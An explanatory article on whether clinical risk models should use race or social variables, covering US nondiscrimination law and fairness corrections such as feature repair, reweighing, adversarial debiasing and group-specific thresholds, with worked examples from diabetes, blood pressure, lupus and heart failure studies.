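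A 2026 study, *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups, similarly found that the equations generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islander and White adults. The full version, which adds the deprivation index and two laboratory measures, also underestimated risk for Pacific Islander and White adults, so the three additions together did not remove the differences between groups. A cleaner test of replacement would compare the basic equations with a version that adds only the index, using the same patients, and report calibration by race.

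### The claim that social data make race unnecessary

The strongest claim for replacing race with social variables accompanied the heart failure registry study, in which ZIP-code data improved predictions for Black patients. In a note quoted by The Hospitalist, Clyde Yancy and Sadiya Khan, two editors of *JAMA Cardiology*, wrote that combining such data with machine learning "obviates race and ethnicity in risk prediction". The study's results give this claim some support. The new models ranked patients by risk about equally well among Black patients and others, with C statistics of 0.74 and 0.75 in a further 553,506 patients, and 0.79 and 0.80 in a separate research cohort. They also did better than logistic regression models that included race.

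Similar C statistics can't show that race is unnecessary, because each one measures only how well a model ranks patients within a group. A model could still underestimate every Black patient's risk, and only checking calibration by group would reveal the error. The comparison with the regression models doesn't settle the question either, because the models differed in method as well as features.

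A hospital would also need to know a patient's race to choose between the team's separate models for Black and non-Black patients, so those models use race more heavily than a single race term does. The social variables improved prediction only for Black patients, which suggests that the same neighbourhood data related to risk differently in the two groups, and a single model without race might not capture that difference. In the southern cohort, education, income and insurance did not make the race adjustment redundant.

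The editors may still be right about some outcomes. With complete data on each patient's circumstances, race would probably add little to many predictions, but the registry had only ZIP code averages. In another editorial on the same study, Eldrin Lewis of Stanford University instead emphasized using such models to reduce the risks they identify, for example by helping patients with little money get the recommended drugs.

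### US law

Federal law neither bans race from risk models nor requires it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Under the text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), an organization must:

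- not discriminate on the basis of race, among other grounds, through its use of these tools;
- make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that have input variables measuring race or another protected trait;
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination, and its Federal Register notice (2026) confirmed that the rest of the regulation remained in force. The section on decision support tools was still in the official online code in July.

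Enforcement of Section 1557 may be weaker than the text implies. The section prohibits discrimination on the same grounds as Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race in federally funded programmes, and uses Title VI's enforcement procedures. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that, under a new final rule, HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning an unequal effect of a neutral policy, to determine discrimination under Title VI. A race-free model that misses more Black patients is a typical case of disparate impact, so a complaint about such a model would probably be harder to win than before.

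On a plain reading, the duty to identify tools covers a calculator with a race term but not a model that uses ZIP-code deprivation, even if the second model has much more unequal errors. A hospital could therefore shorten its list of tools to review by removing race from them, without checking whether patients were better off.

### What the choice can achieve

Changing the race variable can correct a group's average prediction or stop a model from reproducing bias in the records. Which of these a hospital needs depends mostly on the outcome being predicted. If the outcome is reliably recorded, such as death, and a race-free model underestimates it for a minority group, there is a good case for keeping race until better features can replace it. If the outcome is a doctor's decision, such as an admission, the case for leaving race out is stronger, though the Boston model's false-negative rate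 was still 11 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients after race was removed.

How a model handles race has little effect on how well it identifies which members of a racial group will become ill. In the southern cohort, adding race and its interaction with family history raised the AUROC for Black participants from 0.608 to 0.611. Distinguishing risk among Black patients requires individual information, such as an accurate family history or a recent blood pressure reading, and enough Black patients in the data to learn how that information relates to their risk.

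## Correcting the model instead of the variable list

Dropping or replacing race changes which variables a risk model uses. A developer can also keep the same variables and change the feature values, the fitting procedure, the scores, or the threshold for flagging a patient. Free software makes these corrections easy to try. Huang and colleagues tested three of them from IBM's AI Fairness 360 package on their diabetes score.

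| Correction | What it changes | Does the hospital need each new patient's race? | Attribute-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature repair | Values of the features | Yes | Yes |
| Reweighing | How much each past patient counts in the fitting | No | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Goal of the fitting | No | No |
| Separate models by race | Patients used for each fitting | Yes | No |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Scores | Yes | No |
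| Group-specific thresholds | Decision | Yes | No |

Only feature repair is an attribute-level adjustment. Four of the six corrections need the race of every new patient, which is often wrong in medical records. Federal rules also require a hospital that uses race this way to review the tool. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, point out that corrections made before or during fitting require the training data or retraining, while those that adjust finished scores or decisions also work on a model that the hospital bought.

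### Repairing the features

Feature repair, or the disparate impact remover, replaces each value according to the patient's rank within their own racial group, as in the earlier crime example. The formula is

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × M(rank)

M(rank) is the median of the groups' values at that rank, and λ sets the strength of the repair, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose three Black patients live in areas with crime rates of 4, 6 and 8, and three White patients live in areas with rates of 2, 4 and 6. A full repair gives both groups the values 3, 5 and 7.

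The repair works on one feature at a time, so it doesn't change how often features occur together. Suppose half of the patients in each group have no car and half live alone. The two groups already match on both features, so the repair changes nothing. But suppose also that the two conditions are unrelated among White patients, so a quarter of them have both, while the Black patients without a car are the same ones who live alone, so half have both. A model that adds a point for each condition and flags anyone with two points would then flag 50% of Black patients and 25% of White patients.

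The repair also does not account for how a feature relates to the outcome. In the crime example, suppose the yearly risk of a hospital stay is 5% plus 2 points for each unit of crime. The median Black patient has a true risk of 17% and the median White patient 13%. After the repair, both have a crime rate of 5, and a model fitted to equal numbers of each group predicts 15% for both. It underestimates the Black patient's risk and overestimates the White patient's, which is the kind of error that social variables are supposed to remove. Repair makes more sense if the original difference was misleading, for example because a county crime rate mostly reflected which hospital a patient used, but the software can't distinguish these cases.

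Yes-or-no features are also hard to adjust. Every patient with unstable housing has the same value, so there is no order among them to preserve, and the software can equalize the share of yes answers across groups only by changing some patients' answers.

### Changing the fitting

Reweighing leaves the features alone and makes some past patients count for more. The weights make race and outcome unrelated in the training data:

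weight = (share of patients in the group × share with the outcome) / share in the group with the outcome

In the blood pressure data from Boston Medical Center, 51.4% of the Black and White patients were Black, 37.9% had a very high reading, and 23.7% were Black patients with a very high reading. Each Black patient with a very high reading would get a weight of 0.514 × 0.379 / 0.237, or 0.82, and each White patient with one would get 1.30. The model would then be fitted as if both groups had a base rate of 38%, although the recorded rates were 46% for Black patients and 29% for White patients. This helps if the records understate one group's illness, but if the rates really differ, it pushes the model toward underestimating the sicker group's risk.

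*Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of people on Medicaid in which reweighing reduced the bias in postpartum depression scores between Black and White patients more than leaving out race did. In a comparison of several corrections described in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a random forest with reweighing had the most balanced results, with an accuracy of 88%, but its disparate impact score was still only 0.52. This score usually compares the rates at which a model selects people from two groups, and 0.52 is far below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark.

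Adversarial debiasing fits two models against each other. A predictor estimates each patient's risk, and an adversary tries to guess the patient's race from that estimate. The predictor's weights then change to reduce

prediction error − α × adversary's error

so the predictor does best when it is accurate and the adversary guesses badly. A larger α puts more emphasis on hiding race. What the adversary gets to see matters. If it sees only the estimated risk, the predictor has to give the groups similar risks even when their true risks differ. If it also sees whether each patient had the event, similar risks are required only among patients with the same outcome, which is close to equalized odds.

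Training the two models against each other makes the result unstable. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, which studied sex, not race, trained each version from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Unless someone tests the chosen model on patients whose data weren't used to choose it, some of its apparent fairness will be due to chance.

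Fitting a separate model to each racial group is an older idea. It avoids applying one set of weights to every group, but each model learns from fewer patients. In the colorectal cancer study, separate models evened out the false negative rates (FNR) but ranked Hispanic patients by risk less accurately.

### Changing the scores or the threshold

Calibrated equalized odds adjusts the scores a model has already produced. It equalizes one error rate across groups while keeping each group's scores calibrated. It can't also equalize the other error rate because the groups have different base rates. In the group with the lower error rate, it replaces the scores of some randomly chosen patients with the group's average risk.

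Take again the model that misses 45% of hospitalized Black patients and 30% of hospitalized White patients, with a threshold of 20%, and suppose White patients have an average risk of 12%. If the software gives a random 21% of White patients a score of 12%, none of them gets a flag. The White FNR rises to 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30, or about 45%, and the gap is gone. The scores are still calibrated, since about 12% of the randomly chosen patients do go into hospital. But no Black patient is any better off, and the hospital has thrown away useful information about one White patient in five. (The actual method uses average scores instead of a threshold to measure the FNR, but it works the same way.)

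A hospital can close the same gap by using group-specific thresholds to find more Black patients. It keeps the scores as they are and lowers the threshold for Black patients until it misses 30% of them too. As a result, it also calls more Black patients who would have been fine. Dang and colleagues tested several methods of this kind, including one that sets the disadvantaged group's threshold so that sensitivity in that group matches sensitivity in the whole population. They also tested reject option classification, which changes decisions only for patients close to the threshold.

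Group recalibration adjusts risk scores to match the observed rate of disease within each group, instead of equalising error rates between groups. A Stanford team applied it to heart disease risk in more than 25,000 patients aged 40 to 79, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. They ran the model on part of each of four subgroups and based the new scores on the percentage of those patients who had developed the disease. If 22% of the Black patients with a score of 15% became ill, their new score would be 22%.

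### The test on the Florida diabetes score

Huang and colleagues applied feature repair, adversarial debiasing and calibrated equalized odds to the ridge model with all the social variables, which had a Black-to-White FNR ratio of 1.44. Feature repair reduced the ratio to 1.07, and the AUROC fell only from 0.722 to 0.710. Calibrated equalized odds brought the ratio closest to equality but cut the AUROC to 0.550, barely better than chance. The team called that drop unacceptable and preferred feature repair.

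The AUROC's fall to 0.550 is larger than one would expect from the method alone, and the rebalancing of the training data may explain it. The software replaces a patient's score with the group's real rate of hospital stays, which might be about 12%. Models fitted to rebalanced data give scores centred near 50%, so a patient with a replaced score would drop to the bottom of the ranking, however ill they were. If this happened to nearly all the White patients, the AUROC would be about 0.55.

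The repair's success may help explain why the neighbourhood variables had hurt Black patients. If living in a high-crime area had raised their scores, removing that difference should have lowered the scores and increased the share of Black patients the model missed. The ratio moved in the opposite direction. Perhaps the ridge model's weights, taken together, had lowered risk scores for patients living in the typical surroundings of Black patients. But the preprints give only ratios, so the repaired model may instead have missed more White patients.

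The corrections worked less well for Hispanic patients. Repair and adversarial debiasing both overcorrected, so the model now missed White patients disproportionately. The test set probably had so few hospitalized Hispanic patients that two or three of them could move the ratio from its original 1.32 to below 0.80. The team also evaluated each pair of groups separately, but a hospital needs one model that works for everybody.

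In an earlier abstract in *Diabetes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues reported a better result for Hispanic patients. An early version of the score missed 87% of hospitalized Hispanic patients and 77% of hospitalized White patients. After the repair, it missed 62% of Hispanic patients and 64% of White patients, with a C statistic of 0.69. A correction should help both groups, but there is no obvious reason for repair to reduce missed cases in both at once, so the repaired model probably flagged many more people. Its false alarms would show how much of the improvement came from that.

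Simpler choices would have done about as well as repairing the ridge model. XGBoost was close to equality with no correction, and the ridge model without neighbourhood variables was inside the band. The repair also lowered accuracy by roughly as much as the neighbourhood data had raised it. This is hard to see from the summary of the September preprint, which gives an AUROC of 0.72 "after fairness optimization". The repaired ridge model had 0.71, and the hospitalization rates by risk group came from XGBoost, which the team never corrected.

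This is still one of few such tests. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found ten studies that corrected the data before fitting the model. Most resampled or reweighed patients, and only one used the disparate impact remover.

### Separate models and thresholds in Boston

Hu and colleagues tried two corrections on their blood pressure model. They first fit separate regressions to Black and White patients, but the errors still differed greatly between the groups at the usual threshold of 0.5. They then chose a threshold for each group that set its false negative rate to 25%.

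| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 59,353 | 56,218 |
| Had a very high reading | 46% | 29% |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| FNR at a threshold of 0.5 | 43.1% | 73.8% |
| New threshold | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| FPR at the new threshold | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| FNR at the new threshold | 25% | 25% |

The paper presents the first set of results as a bias toward classifying Black patients as having very high blood pressure. But if the model is meant to find people who need help, White patients were worse off, because it missed nearly three-quarters of those with a very high reading. Black patients were the largest group, and the errors fell less heavily on them, but group size can't be the reason because each group had its own model and plenty of data.

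Different base rates are the most likely reason. A moderately accurate model's predictions rarely fall far from the group's average, so it predicts a risk above 50% for many more people when the average is 46% than when it is 29%. However, Hu and colleagues write that they downsampled the Black patients to give both groups the same base rate of 29%, presumably by dropping some of those who had a very high reading. That should have removed most of the gap.

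The published error rates suggest that these particular results came from data without the downsampling. Among patients with a predicted risk above 50%, more than half should have the event. If 29% of Black patients had a very high reading, the published rates imply 166 correct flags and 196 false alarms per 1,000 patients, so only 46% of flags would be correct. If 46% of Black patients had a very high reading, which is the real rate, 64% of flags would be correct, almost the same as for the White patients' model (65%).

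The new threshold for Black patients fits the downsampled data better. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.296 flagged another 18% of the Black patients with a very high reading and another 13% of those without one. At the real base rate, 54% of these added patients had a very high reading, although the model had given each of them a risk below 50%. At a base rate of 29%, the share would be 36%, which is plausible. The two sets of results may describe two versions of the model, and a hospital would need to know which version the threshold was set for.

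The change in thresholds had large effects. These are the numbers if one applies the published rates to all the patients:

| | Black, 0.5 | Black, 0.296 | White, 0.5 | White, 0.245 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | 11,800 | 6,800 | 12,100 | 4,100 |
| False alarms | 8,900 | 13,200 | 2,400 | 18,800 |

This was levelling up, because the corrected models found more patients in both groups. They also produced about two extra false alarms for each additional White patient found and just under one for each additional Black patient. They flag 57% of Black patients and 55% of White patients, which is few enough for a clinic to send each a letter but too many to assign each a nurse.

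Equal false negative rates also left unflagged Black patients at higher risk than unflagged White patients. Among patients the corrected model did not flag, 27% of Black patients had a very high reading, compared with 16% of White patients. The average unflagged Black patient was therefore at higher risk than a White patient who only just qualified for help, at 24.5%. Downsampling may have made this worse because it shifts the predicted odds, as rebalancing did in Florida. Here the real odds would be about 2.1 times the predicted ones (0.854/0.413, the odds at base rates of 46% and 29%). If the threshold of 0.296 came from the downsampled model, it corresponds to a real risk of about 46%, and Black patients would have to be at nearly twice the risk of White patients to get the same help.

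### Two later Florida models

Researchers from the group that developed the diabetes score have since checked models for two other diseases. In *A fair machine learning model to predict flares of systemic lupus erythematosus*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used clinical features and 675 contextual variables to predict which of 28,433 patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease, would have a flare within three months. Adding the contextual variables didn't improve the AUROC, which was 0.67 without them and 0.66 with them.

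The XGBoost model needed no correction. With all the features, its Black-to-White false negative rate ratio was 0.91 and its Hispanic-to-White ratio was 1.04. With clinical features alone, the ratios were 0.90 and 1.03, so adding the social variables barely changed them. The groups' false negative rates were also close across thresholds, which is better evidence than a ratio at one threshold.

This cohort lacked most of the usual causes of a gap. The base rates were nearly equal, at 18.5% for White patients, 19.2% for Black patients and 17.8% for Hispanic patients. The two minority groups had about 7,500 patients each, compared with 495 Hispanic patients in the diabetes cohort. The outcome may still hide some inequality, because the team identified flares from diagnosis codes, so a patient who couldn't get to a clinic during a flare would count as not having had one.

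Equal error rates are also weak evidence that the model is useful here. The paper reports that the tenth of patients with the highest scores accounted for 59.9% of the flare risk, but this seems to be the sum of the flare rates in the top 5% and the next 5%. If about 30% of the top tenth had a flare, compared with 18.4% of all patients, they had roughly 16% of all flares. A clinic that contacted only these patients would miss about 84% of flares, and at that miss rate no group's FNR ratio could exceed 1.19.

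The heart failure study by Yeh and colleagues applied the same three corrections as the diabetes study. In patients with preserved ejection fraction, feature repair raised the Black-to-White ratio from 0.78 to 0.87. In those with reduced ejection fraction, adversarial debiasing lowered the Hispanic-to-White ratio from 1.22 to 0.99. All three methods brought the ratios closer to 1, with some loss in the C statistic.

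Each change may be due to a single patient. The preserved test set had about 283 people, perhaps 28 of them Black patients who had the outcome. If the model missed 40% of the White patients with the outcome both times, it went from missing about 9 of the 28 to missing about 10. That would be a change for the worse, because the ratio would be more equal only because the model missed one more Black patient. The reduced group was larger, but its test set probably had only 10 to 20 Hispanic patients with the outcome. The paper's figure for the Hispanic share of the cohort can't be used to check this, because it is implausible and identical to the one in the lupus paper, so someone probably copied it from one paper to the other.

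The team also highlights a different correction for each form of the disease. The best of three methods will often look good by chance, and the team reports no confidence intervals.

### Choosing between corrections

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which concerns patients on medication for opioid addiction, concludes that no correction is a "silver bullet" and suggests choosing one to fit the circumstances. Reweighing suits a team that can refit its model but doesn't want to change the algorithm. A team with more technical skill can limit the gap in error rates as part of the fitting. Adjusting the thresholds suits a hospital that can't change its model.

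This advice is sensible about cost, but it leaves out the cause of the gap, which matters more. Reweighing can't make up for housing records that are mostly blank for one group, and changing the threshold can't improve how well a model distinguishes higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Dang and colleagues add a useful baseline. They degrade a model's predictions step by step, which tends to make groups more equal, and record how much accuracy the model loses for each gain in fairness. A correction is worth using only if it does better than this baseline. Calibrated equalized odds would be unlikely to do so on the Florida ridge model, since a model that ranks patients almost at random treats everyone alike anyway.

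Correcting a model for one attribute can widen the gap between groups defined by another, depending on the method and on how the two attributes are related. A hospital that evens out errors between Black and White patients should therefore also compare errors between men and women, and between older and younger patients, before and after the correction.

### What equal error rates cost

Critics of equalizing error rates argue that it makes predictions less accurate, treats people with the same risk differently, and can leave every group worse off. The corrections differ in which of these drawbacks they have.

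Repair and adversarial debiasing change the predicted risks. In the crime example, a predicted risk of 15% would be wrong for both the Black and the White patient. This is a serious fault when doctors discuss the score with patients or compare it with a treatment guideline, but a smaller one when the score only sorts a list for phone calls. Calibrated equalized odds avoids this fault but discards information at random.

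Group-specific thresholds don't change any predictions, so calibration and AUROC within each group stay the same. However, patients near the thresholds can be treated differently by race even when their predicted risk is the same. In Boston, a White patient with a predicted risk of 27% is flagged, but a Black patient with the same predicted risk is not.

The drawback of equalizing false negative rates is clearest when the hospital has a fixed budget. At the threshold of 0.5, the Boston models flag about 31,000 patients. If the hospital kept that number but chose thresholds that equalized the false negative rates, both rates would be about 56%, assuming the scores in each group follow bell curves. Among patients with a very high reading, the models would find about 2,900 more White patients and about 3,500 fewer Black patients. Slightly fewer people who need help would get it overall, and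 the loss would fall entirely on the group with more uncontrolled blood pressure. A supporter of equal false negative rates has to accept that result or explain why Boston is different.

In Boston, by contrast, the gap came mostly from base rates, and the models' flags were about equally reliable for both groups. A single threshold on accurate risks is easiest to defend in this case. The argument for a single threshold is weaker where a group's records are poor or the recorded outcome understates its need. A lower threshold for that group then makes up for some of a known error. The objection that it treats equal risks unequally fails, because patients with equal scores did not have equal risks.

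Equalizing also does not have to harm anyone. A hospital can refuse any correction that raises a group's FNR and accept more false alarms instead. The Florida ridge model was a good candidate for this approach. Lowering the threshold for Black patients alone would have reduced the FNR ratio from 1.44 to 1.0 without changing any White patient's flag or any patient's predicted risk. The only drawback would have been more calls to Black patients, which the team could have counted. The team did not include group thresholds among the three corrections it tried.
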